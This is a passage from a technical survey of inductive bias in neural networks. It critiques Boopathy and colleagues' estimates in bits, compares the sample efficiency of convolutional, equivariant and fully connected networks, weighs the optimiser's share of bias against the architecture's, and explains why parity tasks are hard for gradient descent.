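Combined tasks show how much inductive bias a single assumption can supply in such a large space. Suppose each input is a pair of unrelated MNIST images and the learner must label both. The estimate for this task is between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 bits. A learner that already knows the labels are separate problems could solve MNIST twice, which takes about 2 × 10^16 bits, so that knowledge supplies nearly all of the bits. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that neural networks supply so much inductive bias in the same way, by breaking an input into lower-dimensional parts.

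This also explains how a network that fits on one computer can supply 10^41 bits. Picking one file out of all possible one-terabyte files takes at most 8 × 10^12 bits. If any network of that size solves ImageNet, the requirement that the function fit in a terabyte already supplies nearly all of the 10^41 bits. Boopathy and colleagues make a similar point to explain why their numbers are so large. They note that the functions practical programs can compute may occupy a tiny part of the space, and that future work could build such limits into the space.

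### Scores for architectures

To score an architecture, Boopathy and colleagues use its published test error on a task as the target error in the formula. The result is the number of bits that the task requires at that error.

| Model | CIFAR-10, × 10^32 | ImageNet, × 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.250 | 2.063 |
| AlexNet | 2.709 | 2.290 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 3.195 | 2.362 |
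| BiT-L (large convolutional) | 3.453 | 2.449 |
| ViT-H/14 (vision transformer) | 3.513 | 2.461 |

For a given task, these scores depend only on the model's test error. They also have no sensible zero. Lowering ImageNet's target error rate from 10% to 1% raises the estimate by about 13%. Raising the target from 10% to 100% must lower the estimate by the same amount, so a model that got every photograph wrong would still score about 87% as many bits as one that got nine in ten right. Boopathy and colleagues remark that matching a random classifier is trivial, and by the definition it should require almost no inductive bias.

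They observe that moving to a better architecture adds more bits on harder tasks, and interpret this as harder tasks extracting more of the bias present in a model. A simpler explanation is that, under the formula, halving the error adds one bit for every free coefficient, and ImageNet has hundreds of millions of times as many free coefficients as CIFAR-10.

The formula includes only the task's own training set, but BiT-L and ViT-H/14 reached their published accuracy after pretraining on about 300 million additional images. The scores therefore count whatever these models learned from the additional images as inductive bias of the architecture.

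### Sampling hypotheses instead of bounding their share

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, by Boopathy and a partly different group, makes the choice of hypothesis space explicit. It starts from a probability distribution over hypotheses, p_h, and defines the required inductive bias as

I = −log P(test error ≤ ε), for a hypothesis drawn from p_h.

If p_h is uniform over the hypotheses that fit the training data, this definition is the same as the 2023 one. p_h can also be the distribution of networks that a training procedure produces from random starting weights. I then measures what the task requires beyond what the architecture, the optimiser and the data provide.

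Drawing hypotheses until one reaches the target would take far too long, so the method extrapolates:

1. Draw many hypotheses from p_h.
2. Measure the squared error of each one on test data.
3. Fit a curve to the distribution of these errors.
4. Calculate how much of the curve lies below the target error. The negative logarithm of that share is the estimate.

The curve is a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squares of independent Gaussian variables. The reason for using it is clearest for hypotheses that are linear in their parameters. The training data determine one component of such a hypothesis and leave the other free. If the free component is Gaussian, so are the errors on the test inputs, and the total squared error is a sum of squared Gaussians. The squared terms generally have different weights, but the method uses a simpler curve that weights them equally. This curve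 has three adjustable numbers: a scale, an offset and the number of squared terms, or degrees of freedom.

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* applies this to two hypothesis spaces. One is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel specifies the correlation between the values at two inputs, which here is e^(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart. This space has infinitely many dimensions, but one can sample a function's values at the test inputs without representing the whole function, and the experiments used 100,000 samples per task. The other is the space of fully connected networks with nine hidden layers of 512 units. Here the experiments used 100 trained networks per task, with varying starting weights and order of examples.

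| Task | 2023 upper bound | Kernel estimate | Network estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.41 × 10^9 | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.48 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

All figures are in bits. The bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ slightly from those printed in 2023, and two of the tasks changed. Omniglot now has five characters to choose from instead of 20. The target in the new pendulum task is exactly linear (−8 times the angle minus 4 times the angular velocity), so a learner that assumed linearity could solve it from two examples.

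*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* attributes the drop from 10^16 to 2,568 mainly to replacing a bound with a direct estimate, and adds that its kernel space may be more restricted than the 2023 space. The change of space is the more likely cause, because within the 2023 space, calculating directly which hypotheses generalise, instead of using the general theorem, lowers the estimate by at most about half.

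### Extrapolating far beyond the samples

With 100,000 samples, the rarest event one can expect to see has a probability of about one in 100,000, which corresponds to about 17 bits. With 100 networks, the limit is less than 7 bits. The kernel estimate for MNIST, 2,568 bits, corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−773). Of the eight new estimates, only the one for the pendulum, 1.0 bit, is small enough to check against the samples. The others depend on the shape of the fitted curve where there are no data.

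A curve can match the samples closely and still be badly wrong in the low tail. Suppose the squared error is a sum of ten large terms that average 1 each and 1,000 small terms that average 0.001 each. The total averages 11, and nearly all of its variation comes from the large terms. A chi-squared curve with the same mean and variance has about 12 degrees of freedom and gives a probability of about 2^-21 (21 bits) that the total is below 0.5. But the small terms alone add up to about 1, so a total below 0.5 requires hundreds of them to be unusually small at once. The true probability is therefore at most 2^-139 (at least 139 bits). Kernels usually produce directions with very unequal weights, so this kind of error is a realistic risk.

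The tail calculation adds another error, because *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* uses an approximation that is accurate near the middle of the distribution but not far into the tail. For an ordinary chi-squared distribution without an offset, the true number of bits grows without limit as the target error approaches zero, but the approximation never gives more than about 3.2 bits per degree of freedom. At a target of 1% of the average error, it gives 23% too few bits.

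The paper also proves a bound on the error of its estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from S samples differs from the true value by at most

ξ_h + ξ_l + (κ/S)·√(q·ln(2q/δ)).

Here ξ_h measures how far the sampled distribution is from p_h, and ξ_l measures how badly the best curve of the chosen type fits the true distribution of errors. The constant κ is unspecified, and q is the number of moments, such as the mean and variance, that determine the curve. The paper argues that the first two terms can be close to zero, leaving an error that shrinks like 1/S.

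The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality with S² in the exponent, where the standard inequality has S. With this corrected, the last term shrinks only as 1/√S, so it is ten times as large for 100 networks. The theorem also assumes that the errors have an upper limit, but a chi-squared curve has none. Most of the risk, however, comes from ξ_l, the largest logarithmic gap between the curve and the true distribution over all possible errors, including the far tail. Setting ξ_l to zero therefore assumes that the extrapolation works.

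There is less reason to expect a chi-squared curve for the networks, because their outputs are not linear in their weights. The kernel samples may not fit the training data as the definition requires, because the optimisation stopped before it converged, though the paper reports that the distribution of errors had stabilised by then.

### What the kernel estimates measure

The kernel estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot are within about 11% of one another, although the tasks are very different. The width of the kernel may explain this. The closest two MNIST images of different digits are 2.4 apart on the scale used in 2023, and the kernel's correlation at that distance is 0.06. Two typical MNIST images are about 10 apart, and the correlation there is 2 × 10^(−22). If the kernel was applied to pixels on this scale, the training images provide almost no information about the test images,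 and a sampled hypothesis gives the test images nearly independent random outputs.

In that case the estimate measures the chance that a long list of random numbers matches the correct labels. The estimate would be similar for any task with a similar number of outputs, and doubling the number of test images would roughly double it. But the definition refers to the error over the whole distribution of inputs, which should not depend on test set size.

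The comparison with neural networks has the same problem. Because MNIST requires 2,568 bits in the kernel space and 37.6 in the network space, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* concludes that neural networks as a class encode large amounts of inductive bias, more than the choice of a particular architecture adds. These networks do suit MNIST better than this kernel. But a kernel of a suitable width can fit MNIST perfectly and reach a test error of about 1%, so a wider kernel might close much of the gap.

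### Models that score zero bits

Like the 2023 paper, the 2024 paper scores published models, but within its own network space. On MNIST, a linear classifier, a fully connected network, AlexNet and LeNet-5 all score 0.0 bits, and the best model scores 7.7. On CIFAR-10, every model scores 0.0 except DenseNet, a densely connected convolutional network, which scores 7.2. On SVHN, the scores range from 0.0 for a fully connected network to 507.1 for DenseNet.

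According to *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, a score of zero bits means that random members of the hypothesis space do better than the model. This can't be right for accuracy on CIFAR-10, because two of the models with zero bits have published accuracies of around 90%, while plain fully connected networks classify only about half of the test images correctly.

Converting accuracy into squared error probably causes this. The curve describes squared errors, but publications report accuracies, so the method sets a model's squared error to 1 minus its accuracy. A 90% accurate model gets a squared error of 0.1. If squared error is averaged over the ten outputs, as is the default in common software, a model that outputs 0.1 for every class on every image has an error of 0.09, which is lower than the accurate model's. Scores for individual models are therefore unreliable even where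 the fitted curve is good.

### Whether the ranking survives

The four tasks have the same order in all three columns of the table, from lowest to highest: pendulum, MNIST, CIFAR-10, Omniglot. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* takes this as confirmation that tasks with more intrinsic dimensions need more inductive bias. MNIST's ranking below CIFAR-10 is fairly reliable, because its estimate is lower even though its target error is ten times stricter.

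SVHN, which is not in the table, does not fit the pattern. Its 2023 estimate was about 30 times lower than CIFAR-10's. In the network space, CIFAR-10 requires 327.3 bits for an error of 1%. Based on DenseNet's score, SVHN requires 507.1 bits for an error of about 1.6%, and a stricter target can only require more. SVHN therefore requires more inductive bias than CIFAR-10 at the same target of 1%, although it has 19 intrinsic dimensions and CIFAR-10 has 27.

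The network estimates reflect how poorly one kind of network suits a task, as well as the task itself. Omniglot scores high partly because the experiment flattens six images into one list of pixels, and a fully connected network has no built-in tendency to compare them. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* notes this dependence, giving the example that ImageNet would require less bias in a space of convolutional networks. If p_h were the distribution of a training procedure's outputs, and that procedure usually reached the target on every task, all the tasks would score less than one bit and the ranking would disappear.

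An estimate can depend on how hypotheses are sampled, even within one set of functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses findings that networks found by random search, without gradient descent, often generalise well if they fit the training data. It attributes this to random weights favouring functions that a narrower network could also compute. A large share of the interpolating hypotheses sampled this way may generalise, while a uniform draw from the same functions would find almost none that do. The paper adds that the choice of training data cannot replace a bias in the learner. Even if the training inputs come from a distribution that favours the outputs of short programs, a hypothesis that fits the training data can behave arbitrarily on unseen inputs.

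### Later criticism and alternatives

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, object that the measure, a number of bits, does not show where a bias comes from. They raise the same objection to a related measure based on the internal representations of networks. Both measures assign a model a fixed amount of bias on a task, and neither can be used to test competing explanations of what produces that bias.

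Rudoler and colleagues instead estimate the learner's preference itself. When training stops at weights where the training loss could still fall, they assume that an unseen penalty held the weights back and that its gradient exactly cancels the remaining gradient of the loss. If the penalty is λ times the squared length of the weights, this condition determines λ. They recovered known penalties with this method, and also the penalty that theory predicts for stopping gradient descent early in linear regression. The method needs a list of candidate penalties, and a good match does not prove that the list included the right one. It also does not show whether a task requires the estimated preference.

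In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) derive a lower bound on the number of examples that a given learning algorithm needs, even if it can choose them optimally. Part of the bound is meant to represent the mismatch between the algorithm's bias and the task. To measure this mismatch, they divide the inputs into regions and calculate how much the number of examples needed varies between regions. If the target is linear in some regions and curved in others, a linear learner needs much more data in the curved regions, so its mismatch is large.

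This quantity is defined for a learner and a task together, so it does not need a vast hypothesis space. But an algorithm that did equally badly in every region would show no variation and hence no mismatch, so Sugiyama and Uchida limit their interpretation to algorithms that suit at least some of the regions. They leave open how the quantity relates mathematically to earlier work on the bias a task requires.

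## 2018 to 2026: how far data and inductive bias replace each other

Estimates in bits are hard to interpret when the choice of hypothesis space can change them by many orders of magnitude. A more direct way to measure the value of an inductive bias is to give two learners with different biases the same task and count the examples each needs. Theorists have made this comparison for a few artificial tasks, and other researchers have made it experimentally on images, molecules and simple patterns.

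### One filter for every position

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an input, while a fully connected network has a separate weight for every connection. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, calculated how much this sharing reduces the number of samples needed. Their simplest network slides a filter of k weights along an input of d numbers and adds up the results. Adding up the input segments first and applying the filter once gives the same answer, so the learner only has to estimate k weights.

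With noisy labels, the convolutional network, whose filter has k weights, reaches a root-mean-square error of ε after about k/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A fully connected network needs on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the number of values in the input. For a filter of 25 weights and an input of 784 values, d/k is about 31.

However, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that these two results concern different sets of tasks. The first covers only targets that a small filter can express. The second covers all linear targets, so a fully connected network might still learn the filter targets quickly. Proving a separation requires a single task that is easy for one network and hard for the other.

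### The symmetry argument

Li and colleagues found such a task. Each input is 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is positive if the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs to learn this does not depend on d. A fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), however wide or deep, needs a number of examples proportional to d² to get below a certain fixed error.

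Capacity alone cannot explain the difference, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything the convolutional one can. The proof instead uses a symmetry of the training procedure:

1. Rotate all training and test inputs in the same way, which mixes their features. If we also rotate the first layer's weights, every hidden unit receives the same value as before.
2. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation, and each step of gradient descent preserves the match. The network is therefore exactly as good at the rotated task as at the original.
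3. A network that learns the original target must then be able to learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. Gaussian inputs also have the same distribution after a rotation, so the inputs give no hint about which version is the true one.
4. Rotations have so much freedom that the number of clearly different versions is exponential in d².
5. Each label supplies at most one bit, so identifying the right version takes a number of labels proportional to d².

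The convolutional network does not have this symmetry. Its structure groups the features into two halves and sums the squares in each, which leaves only a few numbers to learn. The designer has in effect supplied the information that the fully connected network needs about d² labels to learn.

In a related regression task, the target is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian features, with unknown weights. Li and colleagues show that the convolutional network needs at most d examples, while a learner with the rotation symmetry needs at least d(d + 3)(1 − ε)/2 − 1, where ε is the squared error relative to always predicting zero. For ε = 0.1 and 3,072 features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, these bounds are 3,072 and about 4.25 million examples.

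The optimiser affects the size of the gap. Adam and AdaGrad, two common variants of gradient descent, scale the step for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. But a fully connected network trained with either one still behaves the same when the features are reordered. The example task for these methods is to tell whether two white pixels in a black row are adjacent or have one pixel between them. In a row of 1,000 pixels, any learner unaffected by the order of the features needs at least 100 examples to reach an expected error of 25%. A convolutional network trained on seven examples makes no errors, with 95% probability.

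These tasks suit convolution by design, and most of the proofs require Gaussian inputs. Li and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by which of two colour channels was stronger, and the convolutional networks again did considerably better.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known comparison on ordinary photographs is between convolutional networks and the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and mostly learns from data how to combine them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021) pretrained both kinds of network on subsets of a collection of about 300 million labelled photographs in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. After pretraining on 9 million photographs, a small transformer did much worse on ImageNet than a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation to run, but it did better after pretraining on 90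 million or more.

So data made up for the missing bias somewhere between 9 and 90 million photographs. This 2021 crossover may have happened partly because convolution's assumptions are only approximately right for photographs, so that with enough data the restriction hurts more than it helps. It may also have depended on the particular networks and how they were trained. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched the reported results of transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

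### Built-in symmetry as data grow

Rotations make a cleaner test than photographs because the symmetry is known to be exact for some tasks. A molecule's energy, for example, stays the same when the molecule rotates. A designer can build this symmetry into an equivariant network, whose outputs change in the correct way when its input rotates. The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples.

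In theory, if a task has g symmetric versions of every input, building the symmetry into the model should reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about g. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tests this on points in a ring, where a pattern of g equal petals separates two classes. For values of g from 1 to 12, it searches for the smallest training set with which at least three of five networks reach 80% accuracy.

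More petals also make the task harder, so Adly compared how quickly the requirement grew for each kind of network. Doubling g reduced the symmetric network's requirement, relative to an ordinary network's, by a factor of about 2.4, where theory predicted 2. But the estimate is weak. The more cautious of his two confidence intervals includes no saving, and a repetition with more finely spaced training-set sizes gave an estimate with the opposite sign. He also chose the relative measure after seeing the data, and calls the study exploratory.

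Two of Adly's other results are firmer. A network with the wrong symmetry, which averaged over the same number of rotations but at the wrong angles, did worse than a network with no symmetry. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies matched the symmetric one exactly if it also averaged its predictions over rotated copies of each test input, so the bias helped as much when it came from training and averaging as when it was built into the architecture.

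The evidence at larger scales conflicts. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) cites work by Brehmer and colleagues in which ordinary networks with data augmentation did as well as equivariant ones, given enough computation. But in its own experiments, on networks that predict the forces between atoms, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with a steeper exponent for networks with more built-in symmetry, so their advantage grew with scale.

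When a symmetry improves the exponent, the multiple of data needed to match it without the symmetry grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose the error falls as n^(−0.4) with the symmetry and n^(−0.3) without it, where n is the number of examples. Matching the error from a million examples with the symmetry then takes 100 million without it, and matching the error from 100 million takes about 46 billion. If the exponents were equal, the multiple would be the same at every scale. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better models lowered the learning curve without changing its exponent, so the force-field result, if it holds more widely, would make some biases much harder to replace with data.

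*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the question as still open. Some recent work suggests that enforcing exact symmetry hinders improvement as data accumulate, which fits Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods eventually overtake built-in knowledge. But the tutorial also reports that some networks with built-in symmetry, which turn each part of an input to a standard orientation before processing it, improved faster than augmentation as data grew. Augmentation could be more accurate when data were scarce. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

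### Learning a bias from other tasks

A learner can also acquire a bias from earlier tasks. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) extended the PAC framework to this case. The learner receives a family of model classes and training sets from several tasks, drawn at random from an environment of tasks. It looks for one class that contains a good hypothesis for every one of these tasks. If there are enough tasks, and enough examples of each, the class it picks will also contain good hypotheses for most new tasks from the same environment.

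Baxter's main example is a network whose early layers turn an input into k features. All tasks share these layers, which have W weights, and each task has its own linear classifier on top. With T tasks, the number of examples needed per task is, up to constants and logarithms,

(k + 1 + W/T)/ε².

Each task needs enough examples to fit its own classifier, but the examples needed to learn the common layers are divided among the tasks. With W = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the expression in brackets is 1,000,101 for one task, 10,101 for 100 tasks and 201 for 10,000 tasks. Once the common layers are learned, the number of examples a new task needs depends only on k. However, for the features to be reliable on new tasks, T must be of order W/ε². The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same environment, so it does not apply when features learned from photographs are used on X-rays.

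The earlier tasks can even be artificial. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from an explicit prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by simple rules. They sampled many languages from the prior and adjusted a network's starting weights until it could learn any of them with a little training. This stored the prior in the starting weights, so the network could learn new formal languages from a handful of examples, as a Bayesian learner with that prior would. It could still train on ordinary English text.

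The division between data and inductive bias depends on which examples we count as a task's training data. Suppose a task requires 20 bits beyond its own training set, and examples from related tasks can supply 15 of them. If we count the related examples as training data, the task requires 5 bits of inductive bias. If we instead count what a network learned from them in pretraining as inductive bias, the task requires 20 bits and the network supplies 15, although the learner is the same in both cases. The choice affects both the scores that Boopathy and colleagues gave to pretrained networks and the PAC-Bayes bounds for fine-tuned language models.

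### Guess and check

A network that starts from random weights has no earlier tasks to draw on, so its bias must come from its architecture, its optimiser or both. One way to separate them is guess and check, which replaces the optimiser with random draws of weights, repeated until a network fits all the training examples. If the networks it finds generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture supplies the bias.

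In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that guess and check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD when trained on small sets of images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They proposed what others call the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that do not. On this view, SGD finds networks that generalise well mainly because most networks that fit the training data do so.

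Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison between SGD and guess and check, and traced the similarity to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once a network classifies every training example correctly, and SGD practically stops at that point. Guess and check is unaffected because the scale of a layer's weights in these networks does not change which class the network predicts.

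Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks found by guess and check and 2,000 trained with SGD, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Nearly all of the guess-and-check networks that they trained further with SGD improved. Networks as good as those SGD finds are therefore a small minority of those that fit the training images, and SGD is biased towards them.

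They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better under SGD, but widening had almost no effect on guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Because they used at most 32 training examples, they don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Guess and check is impractical with many more examples, because with two equally likely classes, a random labelling fits 32 examples only once in about 4 billion tries.

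### Why a random network can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises well if a small network could have produced the labels. They call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. Let p be the probability that a student with random weights computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Guess and check then stops after at most about 1/p draws on average, because a copy of the teacher always fits. The learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p hypotheses that was fixed before it saw the data. The finite-class argument applies to that list, and any n above

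(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

is enough, where δ is the probability of failure.

We still have to show that p is not too small. Suppose every weight takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability. The input has 784 features, the teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 1,000. For the student to copy the teacher, ten of its hidden units must have the same incoming weights as the teacher's, which fixes 7,840 numbers. The outgoing weights of these ten units must also match the teacher's, and those of the 990 spare units must be zero, which fixes another 1,000. The incoming weights of the spare units can take any value, because the outputs of those units are multiplied by zero.

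Only 8,840 of the student's 785,000 weights therefore matter, so p is at least 256^(−8,840), or one in 2^70,720. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 490,000 examples are enough, whereas the finite-class bound for the student is 43.5 million. The finite-class bound for a network with the teacher's 10 hidden units is about 435,000, so a designer who doesn't know the right width needs only about 13% more examples.

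The result also bounds inductive bias complexity. If hypotheses are students with random weights, the task requires at most 70,720 bits before any data arrive, and about seven examples supply each bit. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that with still more examples, the share of networks fitting the data that generalise badly becomes exponentially small, so almost no further bias is needed. The numbers are too large to explain accuracy on MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images. But the result shows how choosing *weights* uniformly can strongly favour simple *functions*, since a simple function leaves more weights free and so more networks compute it.

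With continuous weights, p is generally zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by showing that weights close to the right values work nearly as well. If a network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, a random network of width W and depth D that fits the training data has an error of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the VC dimension of the large network grows like W²D², which is 100 million.

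Their theorem also allows some wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, a deep enough network of width W has error of order Wρ. At a width of 1,000, this bound guarantees nothing once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong, so it is far from explaining how networks learn despite ordinary label noise.

### How much the optimiser adds

Further evidence for the architecture's role comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD arrives at a particular function and how probable that function is among random networks that fit the data. They found a strong correlation between the two probabilities and concluded that the architecture is the main source of bias, with the optimiser making a second-order difference. Peleg and Hein object that the estimate for random networks relies on an approximation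 that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; journal version 2025), Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions of seven inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 of these, and most are complicated. The researchers measured the probability that an untrained network expressed a function of each complexity, then multiplied it by the probability that such functions fit the training set. The result closely matched how often SGD found functions of each complexity over 1,000 starting weights and training sets. When they changed the initial weights to weaken the untrained network's bias towards simple functions, generalisation got worse. The architecture's bias has to be strong because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity.

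Larger experiments also seemed to favour the architecture. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used methods from physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training loss and test performance. In most of the tasks, typical low-loss networks did at least as well as those trained by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks.

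Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues much larger ones, so *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied sizes in between, using networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. To count the networks at each level of accuracy, it used a random walk through weight settings. Each visit to a level adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all levels equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many networks each level contains. The longest run took 645 hours.

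The table gives test accuracy for one of their three architectures, the basic one, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set, and "full-batch" is gradient descent that uses all the examples at every step.

| Images and method | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% |
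| MNIST, SGD | 55.9% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| MNIST, full-batch | 58.7% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 31.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SGD | 56.3% | 69.4% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full-batch | 58.8% | 76.5% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. The gap between SGD and random networks shrank between 30 and 300 examples for every architecture on both sets of images, but it grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

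Comparing accuracies in percentage points also makes the random networks look better, because any gap tends to narrow as both accuracies rise. On MNIST, a random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two architectures on MNIST, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST. For all three architectures on both datasets, gradient descent with 300 examples did better than a typical random network with 600, so at this scale the optimiser's bias helped more than doubling the data.

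Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis is not a basic explanation, because which networks count as good depends on the target. A preference for simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the network alone, and good networks are common when the target is simple. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks and found that this preference depends on components such as ReLU units, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signal within a layer). With other components, they could build networks that favour functions of any chosen complexity.

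## 2019 to 2026: which tasks count as hard

Some targets take one sentence to describe and are still very hard for a network to find.

Suppose a lamp is wired to 5 of 50 switches and is on exactly when an odd number of those five are up. This function is called the parity of five bits. A learner sees random settings of all 50 switches, each with the lamp's state, and has to predict the lamp's state for new settings. How hard this task is depends on whether one measures the examples, the inductive bias or the computation it requires.

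### Examples and bias for one parity

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 switches out of 50, so naming the right set takes about 21 bits. If the learner knows that the lamp works this way, the finite-class bound at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives 176 examples, but far fewer are enough. Any two parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 26 examples, the probability that only the right set remains is above 95%.

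Inductive bias complexity is very large if the hypothesis space contains every Boolean function of 50 switches. As with the mail filter, each example supplies one bit, so exact generalisation after 176 examples requires 2^50 − 176 bits of inductive bias, about 1.1 quadrillion. Allowing 10% error lowers this to about 0.53 × 2^50, or 6 × 10^14 bits. Knowing that the target is the parity of some five switches leaves only 21 of the original 2^50 bits undetermined.

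The right algorithm makes the computation easy. A computer can test all 2.1 million sets in seconds. Even if any number of switches might matter, the learner can treat each example as a linear equation in 50 unknowns, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Sixty random examples determine the answer with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds it in about 150,000 steps.

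### Why gradients reveal so little

Gradient descent has much more trouble, because it works from averages over examples. In 1993 Michael Kearns, who later worked on the Ising perceptron bounds, introduced a model of learners that have only averages to go on. Such a learner never sees single examples. It submits statistical queries, each asking for the average of some function of the input and label, and gets an answer that is accurate only to within a set tolerance. Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parities in general. The reason also applies to the lamp:

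1. Write the state of the lamp as +1 or −1. With squared loss, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on the target is an average of the label times some function g of the input. The network's current weights determine g.
2. The product of two different parities is +1 as often as −1, so its average is zero. It follows that, for any g, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average of g².
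3. Scale g so that the average of g² is 1. Over the 2,118,760 candidates, the average squared correlation is then at most 1/2,118,760, which makes a typical correlation no larger than about 0.0007.
4. An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n. For 176 examples this is 0.075, roughly a hundred times the signal. It shrinks to the size of the signal only at about 2.1 million examples, as many as there are candidates.

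So the gradient looks nearly the same whichever five switches control the lamp, until the weights happen to line up with the right ones.

By the same argument, a query with a tolerance of 0.01 can rule out at most 10,000 candidates. A learner therefore needs at least 212 queries if the parity is known to involve five switches, but more than 10^11 if it could involve any set of switches.

| What controls the lamp | Candidates | Finite-class bound | Bias required before any data, in bits | Examples for a typical gradient to show the target |
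|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown switch | 50 | 70 | 2^50 | about 50 |
| Parity of five unknown switches | 2,118,760 | 176 | 2^50 | about 2 million |
| Parity of any unknown set | 2^50 | 377 | 2^50 | about 10^15 |

The three tasks are equally hard by inductive bias complexity. The finite-class bound rises about fivefold from the first task to the last, while the last column rises by a factor of more than 10 trillion. Valiant's cipher shows the same mismatch between the number of examples a task needs and the computation it needs.

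The theorem about queries does not cover everything a network could do. The gradient from a single example is not an average, and someone could in principle design a network that carries out Gaussian elimination. But ordinary training from random weights does not push a network toward that solution.

Wrong labels make the task hard for other algorithms too. If one label in ten is wrong, a batch of 50 examples is free of errors about once in 200 tries, so repeated elimination still works. With 500 switches, an error-free batch of 500 examples occurs only about once in 10^23 tries. No known method is feasible for large noisy parities, and cryptographers base some schemes on the assumption that none exists.

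### Advice for benchmark designers

Boopathy and colleagues hoped that their measure would help people build harder benchmarks. They mainly advise making inputs vary in more directions, because this raises their estimate more than adding finer detail in each direction. Adding classes helps less. Going from 10 to 1,000 ImageNet classes raises the estimate by about five orders of magnitude, which they consider a moderate effect. They recommend few-shot learning, control problems with very limited observations, and image classification that withstands deliberate tampering. They also suggest adding Gaussian noise to the inputs as a way to make almost any task harder.

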